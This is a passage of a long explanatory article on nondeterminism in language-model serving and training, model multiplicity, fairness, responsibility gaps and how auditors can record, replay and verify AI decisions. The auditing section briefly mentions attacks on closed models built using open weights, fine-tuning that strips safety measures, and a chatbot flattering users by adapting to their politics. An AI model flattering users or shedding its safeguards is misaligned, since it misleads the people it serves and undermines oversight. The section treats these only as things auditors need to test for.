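Using FP32 throughout roughly doubles the memory and time needed. Yuan and colleagues therefore proposed LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. It used 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept the share of diverging answers below 3.4%. Greater precision makes flipped tokens rare but still possible. Batch-invariant software eliminates the effect of batch size, but only on a given kind of machine. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that its results still depend on the type of GPU,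 so a company that moves a model to newer chips may get different answers from the same weights.

### What repeatable answers cost

Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer deterministic modes based on batch invariance. These modes are slower, by an amount that depends on the model and the workload. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second, while Zhao and colleagues report losses of up to 74% with vLLM. The modes can also be unfair to other users, because one person's request can slow everyone else's. In one of Gond and colleagues' tests, a server was handling 11 requests at a total of 931 tokens per second. When one of them required a repeatable answer, all 11 had to go through the slower software, and the total fell to 415.

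LLM-42 avoids this by checking tokens after generating them. The server generates tokens quickly in ordinary batches, then recalculates a short stretch of them in a group of fixed size, which always uses the same order of addition. If the two versions agree, the server releases the tokens to the user. Otherwise, it keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, uses the recalculated token at that point and generates the rest again. Only requests that need repeatability are checked. In the test with 11 requests, the server generated a total of 911 tokens per second. The method works because mismatches are rare, although in the worst workload, with every request checked, the server redid 11% of its tokens.

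CoRun, from Zhao and colleagues, fixes the batch size instead. The server processes each user's prompt separately, then generates all the answers together in a batch that always has 256 places, filling any empty ones with dummy tokens. This raised output by 15% to 324% compared with vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The gain is greatest when the server is full. With only one active user, nearly all the work goes into dummy tokens, and CoRun becomes slower than vLLM's mode. Its guarantee also assumes that the hardware, software versions and number format stay the same.

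Zhao and colleagues support that guarantee with a mathematical argument and a test. The test generated at most eight tokens per prompt, far short of token 103, where the Feynman answers first diverged. But it also required the probabilities of the chosen tokens to match exactly at every step, which would catch many rounding differences long before they changed a word.

Both methods deal mainly with the effect of other users' requests, but a server can vary its work in other ways. It may process a long prompt in one piece or several, or reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same text. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets a stricter standard. It defines a system as deterministic if, for a fixed model and set-up, two requests with the same prompt and the same starting point for sampling always produce identical scores for every possible next token,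 down to the last bit.

They tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang against this standard, using two versions of each. With the model Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four versions passed every comparison. The fourth, a version of SGLang's mode, matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between scores calculated while writing an answer and scores calculated by reading the same text back in. With Gemma 3 4B, all four versions failed some comparisons in every category. In one version of vLLM's "batch-invariant" mode, changing the batch altered the scores in 103 of 296 comparisons.

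These differences were in scores, and many would never change a word of the output. Qin and colleagues say they need not be bugs. Still, a deterministic mode's guarantee may hold for one model but not another, and an operator would have to test the particular combination to find out.

Vosti, the system Qin and colleagues built, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It also has a computer-checked proof that relies on assumptions about the compiler and the GPU. It generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but on a realistic series of sessions it was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and both programs' default modes. It currently runs on a single GPU and does not support mixture-of-experts models, such as Kimi K3. In some of these models, each expert can process only a limited number of tokens at a time, so one user's request can affect another's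 even without rounding differences. Qin and colleagues add that determinism does not guarantee correctness, since a program that always returned zero would meet their definition.

### Hidden dates and silent updates

All of these remedies work only if the model and its input stay the same. Users of a hosted service often cannot tell whether either has changed.

Many services give the model text that the user never sees, including the current date. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on standard tests and changed only this date, using every day of 2024. None of the multiple-choice questions depended on the date, but accuracy on them differed by up to 6 percentage points between a model's best and worst days. On mathematical reasoning, the largest gap was 14 points. Two ordinary days would differ less, because these gaps are between extremes. In a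 comparison on one model, the date caused slightly more variation in accuracy than batch size, number format or type of GPU.

The same study contains some evidence that hosted models can be consistent. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 over one week at temperature 0, with its reasoning switched off. They ran each test twice a day, and the two scores agreed every time. Identical scores don't prove identical answers, but multiple-choice answers are short and have little room to differ. The scores did change from one day to the next, as far as the researchers could tell because of the date. This isn't strictly non-determinism, because the full input was different, but a user who typed the same question on both days had no way of seeing that.

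Providers also change the model itself. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see without a matching public disclosure. The change may be to the weights, a safety filter, the hidden instructions, or the rules that decide which model handles a request. The name a customer uses may refer to several models over time. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" in service from May 2024 while moving it to successive new versions. All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently referred to. None gave outsiders enough information to confirm that the model in service was the one described in its published safety tests. Setting the temperature to 0 or fixing the seed does not prevent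 these changes.

Outsiders can detect some of these changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 access points run by ten providers for more than four months, sending each an hourly request and recording the probabilities of a single token. It found 11 likely changes across 71 access points at Chutes, 9 across 14 at Fireworks, and none across 19 at OpenAI. A shift in these probabilities shows that something has changed, but it doesn't show what changed or whether the change matters to users.

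*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The same article gives a baseline from 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked two OpenAI models the same questions again without any change of version. The answers differed from the earlier ones 2.8% of the time for one model and 7.0% for the other. Only a difference well above such a baseline is good evidence of an update.

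### Who can remove the variation

| Source of variation | What kind it is | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | A choice | The operator; users only where the provider allows it |
| Rounding combined with changing batches | An engineering cost | The operator, by accepting slower or more complicated software |
| Different GPUs or number formats | An engineering cost | The operator, by keeping one set-up or paying for higher precision |
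| Hidden text such as the date | The provider's choice, outside the user's control | The provider, by fixing or disclosing it |
| Silent updates | The provider's choice, outside the user's control | The provider, by keeping dated versions in service |

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines controls every row of this table. The customer of a hosted service controls the first row at most, and can reduce the last by asking for a dated version. The provider decides whether to make any fix that requires engineering. According to *GYROval*, hosted services currently offer no guarantee of deterministic answers.

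*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that an organisation can tolerate differences between runs as long as they don't affect anything its decision process relies on. For the bank, whether a difference matters depends on how close the applicant is to the cut-off. Suppose the bank refuses anyone with a risk value of 0.794 or more. In BF16, the nearest available values are about 0.793 and 0.797, so a rounding difference could turn our applicant's refusal into an approval, but it would be harmless to someone with a value of 0.3. A small credit-scoring network could easily run in FP32, where neighbouring values are less than a ten-millionth apart, so very few applicants would be close enough to the cut-off for rounding to change the decision.

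## Non-determinism in training: equally accurate models that disagree

Even if the bank's network returns 0.794 for our applicant every time, the supplier could retrain it on the same records and get a network that is just as accurate overall but gives this applicant a risk value low enough to get the loan. Cooper and colleagues therefore recommend thinking of a credit score as a spread of possible scores, one for each model that the same training code might have produced, although the applicant sees only one of them.

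### How one procedure leads to different models

Training usually starts from random weights, and the starting point can affect the result. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a tiny model that calculates w1 × income + w2 × savings, with both inputs on a scale from 0 to 1. In the bank's records, every borrower has the same figure for both, and the right score equals that figure. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit these records perfectly. Because the two inputs are always equal, each correction changes both weights by the same amount. Training that starts from weights of 0.8 and 0 ends at 0.9 and 0.1, while training that starts from 0 and 0.8 ends at 0.1 and 0.9. Both models score every past borrower correctly, but for a new applicant with an income of 1 and savings of 0, the first returns 0.9 and the second 0.1.

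The order of the training examples also affects the final weights, since each correction starts from the weights that the previous one left. Suppose one example is best fitted by a weight of 1 and another by a weight of 0, and each correction moves the weight halfway. Starting from 0, the weight ends at 0.25 if the first example is used first and at 0.5 if it is used second. Training programs normally shuffle the examples. Many also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each step so that the network doesn't depend on a few of them.

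An operator can repeat all of these random choices by fixing the seed, but this does not control the rounding differences from hardware and software, which arise in training as well as at run time.

To separate the sources of randomness, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained small networks in pools of 100, varying only the initial weights, the data order or the dropout within each pool. On three tabular datasets, the initial weights generally caused the most disagreement, and varying everything at once gave much the same result as varying them alone. The three sources were harder to tell apart on two image datasets, but those tests also used a different kind of network.

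### Defining and counting the disagreements

Model multiplicity occurs when several equally accurate models differ in their individual predictions or inner workings. Predictive multiplicity is the narrower case where their predictions for the same person conflict. Researchers call the collection of good models the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same event.

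Let L(f) be the error of model f on test data, L* the lowest error of any model of the kind under consideration, and ε the extra error that someone is prepared to tolerate. The Rashomon set is then

R(ε) = {f : L(f) ≤ L* + ε}

If the best model is wrong 10% of the time and ε is one percentage point, every model that is wrong at most 11% of the time belongs to the set. Two models f and g in the set show predictive multiplicity if f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one person x. Nobody can list every neural network in such a set, so researchers train a pool of models and keep those accurate enough to belong to it.

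*The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues, 2024) defines multiplicity more broadly, as occurring when two models perform similarly on every measure the developer cares about but differ by more than a set amount on some other measure. That measure could be how much information a model leaks about the people whose data trained it, so the choice of model can affect those people even if the model is never used to make a decision about them.

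Two models can each get 90 of the same 100 yes-or-no loan decisions right and still disagree about as many as 20 applicants. If they make the same 10 mistakes, they agree about everyone. If their mistakes fall on different people, they disagree about 20, because one model is right and the other is wrong about each of those people. In general, the number of disagreements is 20 minus twice the number of shared mistakes.

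Adding models can increase the number of people who get conflicting decisions. Ten models with 90% accuracy could each be wrong about a different ten of the 100 applicants. Every applicant would then get conflicting decisions, even though nine of the ten models agree about each person. Ambiguity, a common measure of the share of people about whom at least two models in the set disagree, would be 100%.

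High ambiguity figures are therefore less alarming than they look. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, cite estimates that multiplicity affected 44% of cases with linear models and 69.4% with decision trees in the defendant data used to study COMPAS. These figures don't distinguish cases where the models were evenly split from cases where they were nearly unanimous. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that the problem depends on how far the models' predictions overlap, and that it may be much milder than worst-case analysis suggests. The size of the Rashomon set is also a poor guide to how much models disagree. In Apicella and colleagues' tabular tests, changing the data order or dropout tended to produce more near-best models than changing the initial weights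 did, but those models disagreed less.

### Fairness that changes from run to run

In 2021, Qian, Pham and colleagues tested how much variation remains when the seed is fixed (*Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*). They ran each of 27 techniques for training image-recognition networks, 22 of them designed to reduce bias, 16 times with the same network, data, settings and seed. The initial weights and data order were therefore identical, so any differences between runs could only come from software effects such as parallel processing and rounding.

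Demographic parity is a measure of gender bias that compares how often a model gives each group a particular result. For one technique, it ranged from 27.3% to 39.9%. This 12.6-point spread, for which the study is best known, was the largest in the study. On another task, the same measure varied by less than 0.1 points for an unmodified network. But small differences can matter near a legal limit. On a related measure, one run scored 17.9% and an identical rerun 20.4%, on either side of a 20% threshold that has figured in a US legal case.

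A single run could also make a harmful technique look helpful. One method for reducing bias showed 6.1% bias in one run, compared with 7.8% in a run of the ordinary network. Averaged over 16 runs, the method made bias worse, with 8.7% compared with the ordinary network's 7.4%. Qian and colleagues found that only 34.4% of the 32 relevant papers they surveyed had used more than one training run.

Newer models have the same problem when the seed varies. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech-recognition model using 460 hours of recordings and six different seeds. The six versions' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on test speech similar to the training recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on a more varied collection of speakers. Testing only on the familiar kind of speech would not have revealed the larger differences.

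The researchers also varied how much the model compressed the audio. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression for 8.3%. For the gender and age gaps, compression accounted for about 90%. Every run began from the same weights, so the seed could affect training only through data order and dropout. Most of the spread remained when they turned dropout off, which suggests that data order was the main source. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced the seed's influence but didn't remove it.

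### A thousand models for medical images

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, looked at individual patients. They trained 50 models for each combination of four network designs and five collections of medical images (abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays), making 1,000 models, plus another 500 to study the effect of network size. The networks had already been trained on ordinary photographs. The researchers replaced the last layer with random weights and trained the whole network on the medical images. Within each group of 50, they varied only those random starting weights.

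Only two of the 1,000 models differed significantly from the best in their group on the researchers' main statistical test. Performance on the validation images, which developers use to choose a model, poorly predicted performance on new images. The model for which the researchers had tuned the training settings did not perform unusually well.

Some of the models counted as "equally valid" would probably turn out to differ in accuracy if there were more test data. In one group of breast ultrasound models, accuracy varied by as much as 16%, but with only 156 test images, the variation could have been due to chance. A more sensitive test, which compares two models on the same images, found more differences. With one design on abdominal CT scans, only 12.2% of the models were indistinguishable from the best on the test images.

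The share of images on which the 50 models were not unanimous ranged from 1.2%, for blood cells with one model design, to 50%, for breast ultrasounds with another. Two models picked at random disagreed on about 0.4% of images in the blood-cell group and 10.6% in the ultrasound group. This rate is more useful to a patient because it estimates the chance that retraining would have changed the diagnosis.

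Lockfisch and colleagues cite a result that well-calibrated networks trained with different seeds disagree about as often as they are wrong. In the loan example, that would mean 10 disagreements in 100. The ultrasound group, with an average error rate of 11.5%, fits this well, but the X-rays do not. With the same network design, two X-ray models disagreed on fewer than 3% of predictions, although even the best model was wrong 16.4% of the time. Most of their mistakes were therefore shared, so agreement between models is weak evidence that a diagnosis is right.

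### The same answer for different reasons

Models can give a person the same score and still differ in what they rely on. In the example of income and savings, both models give a score of 1 to an applicant with a value of 1 for each input. Exact explanations attribute 90% of that score to income in the first model and 10% in the second.

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, measured this effect in language models that sort texts into two classes. In each setting, they fine-tuned 200 copies of a model with different seeds and kept a group whose accuracy did not differ significantly. They then selected texts on which all these models gave the same answer, and used the same method throughout to score how much each word contributed. They measured stability as the correlation between one model's word scores and the average of the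 others', where 1 is a perfect match and unrelated explanations would give about 0.

In the easiest task, every sentence in one class contained the name "John" and every sentence in the other contained "James". The explanations were almost perfectly stable and picked out the name. When the researchers replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class, stability for that class fell to about 0.7, although all the models still classified the texts perfectly. Explanations were also less stable when the task was to separate news articles from opinion pieces than when it was to separate astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts, where the vocabulary is more distinctive.

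Part of the drop to 0.7 may come from the explanation method, which scores only the words that are present and so cannot show that a name is missing. The models may have differed less than their explanations did. Apicella and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results, but they found the same pattern with four explanation methods. On tabular data, models with different initial weights usually shared fewer of their most important inputs, even when they made the same prediction. Disagreement between methods about a single fixed model is a separate problem.

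An applicant could therefore get accurate advice that soon stops working. If the bank uses the model that relies on savings, it might tell the applicant to save more. Retraining might then produce the model that relies on income, and the extra savings would hardly count.

### Does the refused applicant have a complaint?

The argument that multiplicity wrongs the applicant starts from the premise that a bank should be able to justify refusing someone. The bank justifies using its model on the grounds that it predicts defaults accurately. If another model predicts them equally well and would approve the loan, accuracy cannot explain why the bank used the one that refuses. The refusal then depends on a random seed rather than on anything the applicant did. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) credits Black, Raghavan and Barocas with the phrase "crisis of justifiability"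 for this situation.

The argument is too broad. In the example of ten models, every applicant whom most of the models refuse could point to one that would approve. An applicant has a much stronger complaint if the good models split evenly, because the split is evidence that the bank doesn't know whether that applicant will repay. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that when good models conflict sharply over a person, they are arguably unable to make a reliable prediction for that person, however accurate they are overall.

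The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman deny that an isolated arbitrary decision wrongs anyone. They consider several meanings of "arbitrary" and choose to call a decision procedure arbitrary when it serves the decision maker's own aims badly. A lender that chooses borrowers badly loses money, but it has no general duty to applicants to be good at making a profit. Nor does a single mistake make a procedure arbitrary, since every procedure makes some. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which Creel co-wrote, points out that by this definition a model from the Rashomon set cannot be arbitrary.

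Creel and Hellman argue that arbitrary decisions become wrong when they are made at scale. Someone refused by one bank can try another, but if all the banks use the same model, or models trained on the same data, that person may be unable to borrow at all. Exclusion that severe needs a justification. An arbitrary model provides none, and even a model that serves the banks well may not be enough. They propose picking at random from a set of good models for each decision. If two models each find nine of the ten best job applicants but miss a different person, picking between them at random gives both of those people a chance.

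This argument is persuasive for a single refusal by a private lender. It is less persuasive where people have a right to a decision based on particular criteria, as Creel and Hellman acknowledge. Lockfisch and colleagues argue that medicine is such a case, because patients are entitled to consistent treatment based on evidence. The applicant who followed the bank's advice to save more may also have a claim, since Creel and Hellman accept that people can be wronged when they rely on criteria a decision maker has announced.

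Cooper and colleagues object to another part of the argument, the assumption that an algorithm that involves randomness is still reproducible at a higher level. This assumption holds if probability theory describes the randomness, but the effects of software and hardware on training may not follow any stable probabilities.

People who might be subject to such decisions seem to disagree with the philosophers. Meyer and colleagues surveyed crowdworkers about several kinds of decision. Learning about multiplicity made them doubt the fairness of the outcomes more than the appropriateness of using a model. They strongly opposed ignoring the disagreement between models, and choosing at random was their least favourite solution. They most wanted a human expert to decide the disputed cases. These preferences don't refute Creel and Hellman, but they suggest that people might complain if a bank announced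 it was using a lottery.

### Multiplicity as an opportunity

If many models are equally accurate, a developer can choose one that is fairer, or one simple enough for people to follow, without giving up accuracy. This matters in US discrimination law. A lender whose model disadvantages a protected group can defend it by showing a business need, but may still be liable if the other side shows that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose.

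Jain and colleagues doubt that the Rashomon set offers as much choice as this suggests. An employer choosing 10 people from 25 qualified applicants has more than 3.2 million equally useful selections. In a case study of places in a healthcare programme, the researchers compared good models' selections with all the equally useful selections possible. The models missed many of the less discriminatory ones and repeatedly left out the same people. One reason is that, because of the data, every good model can rate some qualified people as risky. Choosing among models at random, as Creel and Hellman propose, would not help those people much.

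A developer who trains 50 models and keeps the one with the smallest fairness gap between groups may be picking a lucky result, and the gap could widen with new applicants. The search is still worthwhile, but the developer should check the chosen model on data not used to choose it.

### Fixing, averaging and abstaining

Fixing the seed makes training easier to repeat. Apicella and colleagues advise recording separate seeds for the initial weights, the data order and dropout, along with the hardware and software. PyTorch, a widely used program for training networks, also has a deterministic mode, though Cooper and colleagues note that it can slow training considerably. These steps let an investigator rebuild the model that refused the applicant, but they don't justify using seed 1 instead of seed 2. If every bank bought the model trained with seed 1, they would all refuse the same people.

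Averaging many models reduces the influence of any one seed. For the applicant with an income of 1 and no savings, the average of the two small models is 0.5. This average would vary less between training runs than either model's answer, but nothing in the records would show which model was right. Meyer and colleagues warn that combining models can hide the disagreement and make a decision harder to challenge. A bank that averages should therefore also report the spread of the models' answers. But Ganesh and colleagues point out that training enough copies of a large, complex model to measure multiplicity is often impractical because of the cost.

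The third remedy is to abstain when the models disagree. Lockfisch and colleagues tested groups of two, five and ten models that gave a diagnosis only when all members agreed. The groups were more accurate on the images they judged and, in most tests, more consistent with other groups of the same size, though breast ultrasounds were an exception with two of the designs. Larger groups left more images undecided. No group could catch mistakes that all its members shared, which was a serious weakness with the X-rays.

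Abstaining requires someone with the time and authority to decide the unresolved cases. A doctor can examine them in a hospital, but at a bank, abstaining may mean that the applicant doesn't get the loan. Abstaining may also affect some groups more than others. Ganesh and colleagues cite several studies in which models disagreed more often about members of certain demographic groups. Those people would then wait longer for an answer or depend more often on a loan officer's judgement.

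## What opacity and non-determinism do to audits and accountability

A system can be opaque without being non-deterministic, and non-deterministic without being opaque.

| | Same input, same result | Same input, possibly different results |
|---|---|---|
| **People can follow how it works** | A small decision tree | A public lottery |
| **Opaque** | A fixed neural network run deterministically | A language-model service |

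Opacity and non-determinism are separate problems, and solving one may do nothing about the other. A small decision tree has neither problem, because anyone can read it and predict its answer. A public lottery is non-deterministic but not opaque, since its rules are just as easy to understand but nobody can predict the draw. The bank's network, run deterministically, is opaque. It returns 0.794 for our applicant every time, and nobody can say why. A commercial language-model service usually has both problems.

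### The argument that nobody can answer for the system

When something goes wrong, people expect an account of what happened. The encyclopedia article *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it becomes to say who is responsible. The worry can be set out as an argument:

1. To hold someone answerable for a system's decision, a court or regulator has to establish what the system did.
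2. It has to establish why the system did that.
3. It has to establish what the system's maker or operator could have foreseen.
4. Opacity and non-determinism make these things impossible to establish.

If all four premises are true, nobody has to answer for the decision.

Non-determinism makes it harder to establish what a system did. If a customer disputes a chatbot's answer and the company kept no copy, asking the question again proves little, because the answer may differ. A reliable copy establishes what the chatbot said, however random the process was. But it doesn't show why the chatbot said it, which opacity makes harder to find out.

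Opacity and non-determinism limit what a network's maker can foresee. The maker can't predict from an opaque network's weights how it will respond to an untested input, and if the system is also non-deterministic, even a tested input may get a different answer next time. But the maker may still know how often a given kind of answer occurs. If a harmful answer appears in 8 of 1,000 test runs, the maker should expect about 8,000 such answers when the service handles the question a million times, and can't claim that they were unforeseeable.

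The second and third premises are also false for some kinds of liability. Under strict liability, a defendant has to pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. The injured person has to show that the product or activity caused the harm and, for products, often that there was a defect. A court may therefore never need to ask how the network works or what its maker foresaw. It still needs to know what the system did, so a missing record can damage such a claim more than an unreadable network can.

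Strict liability suits physical injuries better than the loan applicant's case, because refusing a loan is not in itself a wrong. The applicant has to show that the refusal broke some standard, such as discrimination law, and whether it did may depend on the reason for the refusal.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that learning machines cause some harms for which nobody is responsible. It starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. An ordinary machine's operating manual describes what the machine will do, and so passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. The operator is then responsible for the consequences if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it has a fault.

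A machine that keeps learning after it is sold breaks this arrangement, because no manual can describe what it will do later. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing a costly absence from a meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually minimise waiting times overall, but could not have predicted or prevented this wait. Opacity adds to the problem because, Matthias says, people can test a neural network but can't inspect the information inside it or, more importantly, see what is missing.

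The argument is weaker for the bank's network because its weights stay fixed after training, so the supplier could have tested the same model that refused the applicant. Matthias also concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. This concession is important because a company that can't predict every action still controls whether to sell the machine, for what uses and with what safeguards. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) similarly observe in *Accountable Algorithms* that choosing an uninterpretable system over an interpretable one is itself a design decision.

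Matthias replies that there may be no safe alternative. That is a good answer for another of the paper's examples, a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist, but a poor one for a bank that could have used a short decision list.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that responsibility gaps existed before learning machines. Bureaucracies and companies already spread decisions over so many people that each has an excuse. An automated car's crash might involve its driver, the carmaker, two software companies, a regulator and the agency that licensed the driver. AI makes such cases more common and makes it harder to work out who is responsible.

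Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that there are four responsibility gaps, of which Matthias described only the gap in blame. A doctor who can't explain a computer-assisted diagnosis to a patient illustrates the gap in moral accountability. A public agency that can't explain its decisions to citizens leaves a gap in public accountability. The fourth gap, in active responsibility, opens when engineers or managers don't regard preventing harm as part of their job. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "legal solutionism" for the hope that new liability rules alone will close these gaps. Their criticism is fair, because strict liability could get an injured patient compensated, but the doctor still couldn't explain the diagnosis.

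### How many times an auditor has to ask

In the Feynman experiment described earlier, 0.8% of the answers said "New York City" instead of "Queens, New York". That difference was harmless, but suppose a dangerous response is just as rare. The chance that one run doesn't show it is 0.992, so the chance that 100 independent runs all miss it is

0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45

An auditor who asks 100 times will therefore miss the response about 45% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the auditor needs n runs, where

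0.992ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.992 ≈ 373

If an auditor asks a model the same question 100 times and gets no dangerous response, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the rate of dangerous responses to that question is below about 3%. At 373 runs per question, testing a thousand questions would take 373,000 runs.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and the rate is constant. The rate may change when the server is busy, so auditors should spread their runs over different times and loads.

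Non-determinism also complicates the test in which an auditor submits two applications that differ only in birthplace. With a deterministic network, one pair shows whether birthplace changes this applicant's result. Suppose the bank uses a language-model service that refuses the applicant 10% of the time, whatever the birthplace. The two answers will differ in 18% of pairs by chance (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). If a foreign birthplace raised the refusal rate from 10% to 15%, the auditor would need nearly 700 runs of each application for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

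Opacity also forces auditors to guess which inputs to test, because they can't read the rule. An application form with 40 yes-or-no questions has 2⁴⁰ possible sets of answers, about 1.1 trillion. At 1,000 a second, testing them all would take 35 years. Kroll and colleagues point out that a test reveals little about untested inputs, even ones that differ only slightly from those tested.

For a simple system, an auditor can remove this difficulty by reading the program as well as testing it. If a decision tree has eight end points, the auditor can see which applicants reach each one, test one applicant from each group, and know how the program treats everyone.

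### What access an auditor needs

Auditors who can only submit inputs and read outputs have black-box access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this is not enough. White-box access lets auditors examine the network's weights and its internal values as it runs, and train it further. Outside-the-box access, as Casper and colleagues call it, covers the training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

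One argument for giving auditors a network's weights is that a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but can't, without further assumptions, show that there are none. Another is that audits are more efficient with the weights. An auditor who has them can calculate at once how a slight change in each input would affect the score. Without them, the auditor has to change the inputs one by one, which takes 5,001 queries for a network with 5,000 inputs. Researchers used the weights of open models to design several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, two closed models.

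Further training can also reveal abilities that don't appear in a model's normal responses. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures by training it on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor who only asks the model questions might conclude that it can't produce dangerous material, when it has just been trained to refuse.

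Their most ambitious claim is that looking inside a model can provide evidence that a failure won't happen. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot flatters users by adapting to their politics. Asking it questions can only produce examples of its behavior. If no classifier could tell from the network's internal values whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't adapt. But this is hard to establish, because a better classifier might succeed where one has failed.

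An auditor with access to a network's weights can search for failures more efficiently, or train the network further, without understanding how it works. The case for white-box access is therefore strong even if research on explaining networks makes little progress. Access to the weights doesn't itself make a network understandable, and Casper and colleagues accept that thorough analysis of large models remains an open challenge.

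*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, which provides evidence about the actual system, works regardless of what is inside it, and carries fewer risks than handing over the weights. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That claim is too strong for a language-model service, which may give a different answer on the next run or after an unannounced update.

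Still, an auditor who tests only a copy of the weights does not test the hidden instructions, safety filters and server load that affect what customers receive. The two papers are compatible, since *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* leaves open when auditors need more than the minimum. Auditors can use a copy to look for failures and the live service to measure how often those failures occur.

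Developers worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses on the developer's own servers, or in secure rooms on its premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. Remote access needs careful design because some intermediate results could let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

### Recording, reproducing and explaining a decision

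A company may be able to record a decision but not reproduce it, or reproduce it but not explain it.

Operators of every system in the two-by-two table can log each input and output with the time and model version, and these logs are enough to settle many disputes. But Kroll and colleagues warn that a program logs only what its programmers chose to log, and that anyone with access to a log file can rewrite it. Operators therefore restrict access to important logs or send them to a separate machine.

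Reproducing a decision means running the system again and getting the same result. To replay an answer from a language model, an investigator needs:

- the exact weights
- the full input, including hidden instructions, the date, the earlier conversation and any documents the system looked up
- the temperature and other sampling settings, and the seed
- the versions of the serving program and the software it depends on
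- the type and number of GPUs, and the number format
- the batch size and the way the server divided up the work, or software whose results don't depend on them.

Fixing the seed alone does not guarantee that even the random draws will repeat. Gond and colleagues explain that a standard sampling function can give different draws when the batch changes. SGLang's developers wrote a replacement that always chooses the same token for the same input and seed.

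Repeatability need not slow a service down much if few requests need it. In one of Gond and colleagues' tests, 2% of requests required repeatable answers, and their system's median response time was 2.21 seconds, compared with 2.15 seconds for the ordinary software. However, the customer has to ask for repeatability in advance. If the original answer came from the ordinary mode, later runs in the repeatable mode will all give the same result, but that result may differ from the disputed one. A regulator who wants to replay a bank's loan decisions would have to require the repeatable mode before the bank makes them.

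Replaying a run is harder with agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, often using tools such as databases and websites. If each of an agent's 20 steps has a 99% chance of repeating, the whole run has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰). To raise that to 99%, each step would have to repeat 99.95% of the time. The websites may also have changed since the original run.

*Transparency in Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey by Raza, Radwan and colleagues, argues that explanation methods designed for single predictions serve agents poorly. It proposes a standard record for agents and calls for people to be able to inspect plans, memory, and tool inputs and outputs, among other things. With a record that detailed, an investigator could use the recorded inputs to replay each step separately. There would still be an 18% chance of a mismatch somewhere, but a mismatch at step 3 would no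 longer affect step 4, so the investigator could check all the other steps.

A perfect replay of the bank's network returns 0.794 again, but doesn't by itself explain the score. Replays do make controlled experiments possible, though. The investigator can change only the birthplace and attribute any difference in the score to that change.

### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

Replaying one decision doesn't show that the bank used the same network for everyone, or that it chose the network before it knew who would apply. Kroll and colleagues use the term procedural regularity for applying the same announced rules in every case. They want decision makers to prove this without publishing the rules, which may be trade secrets or help people cheat.

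One tool is a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. Before any applications arrive, a bank uses its file of weights and a secret key to compute a short string of characters, which it publishes. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the bank can't feasibly find a different file that matches it. If a court later orders the bank to hand over the file and the key, the court can check whether they match the published string.

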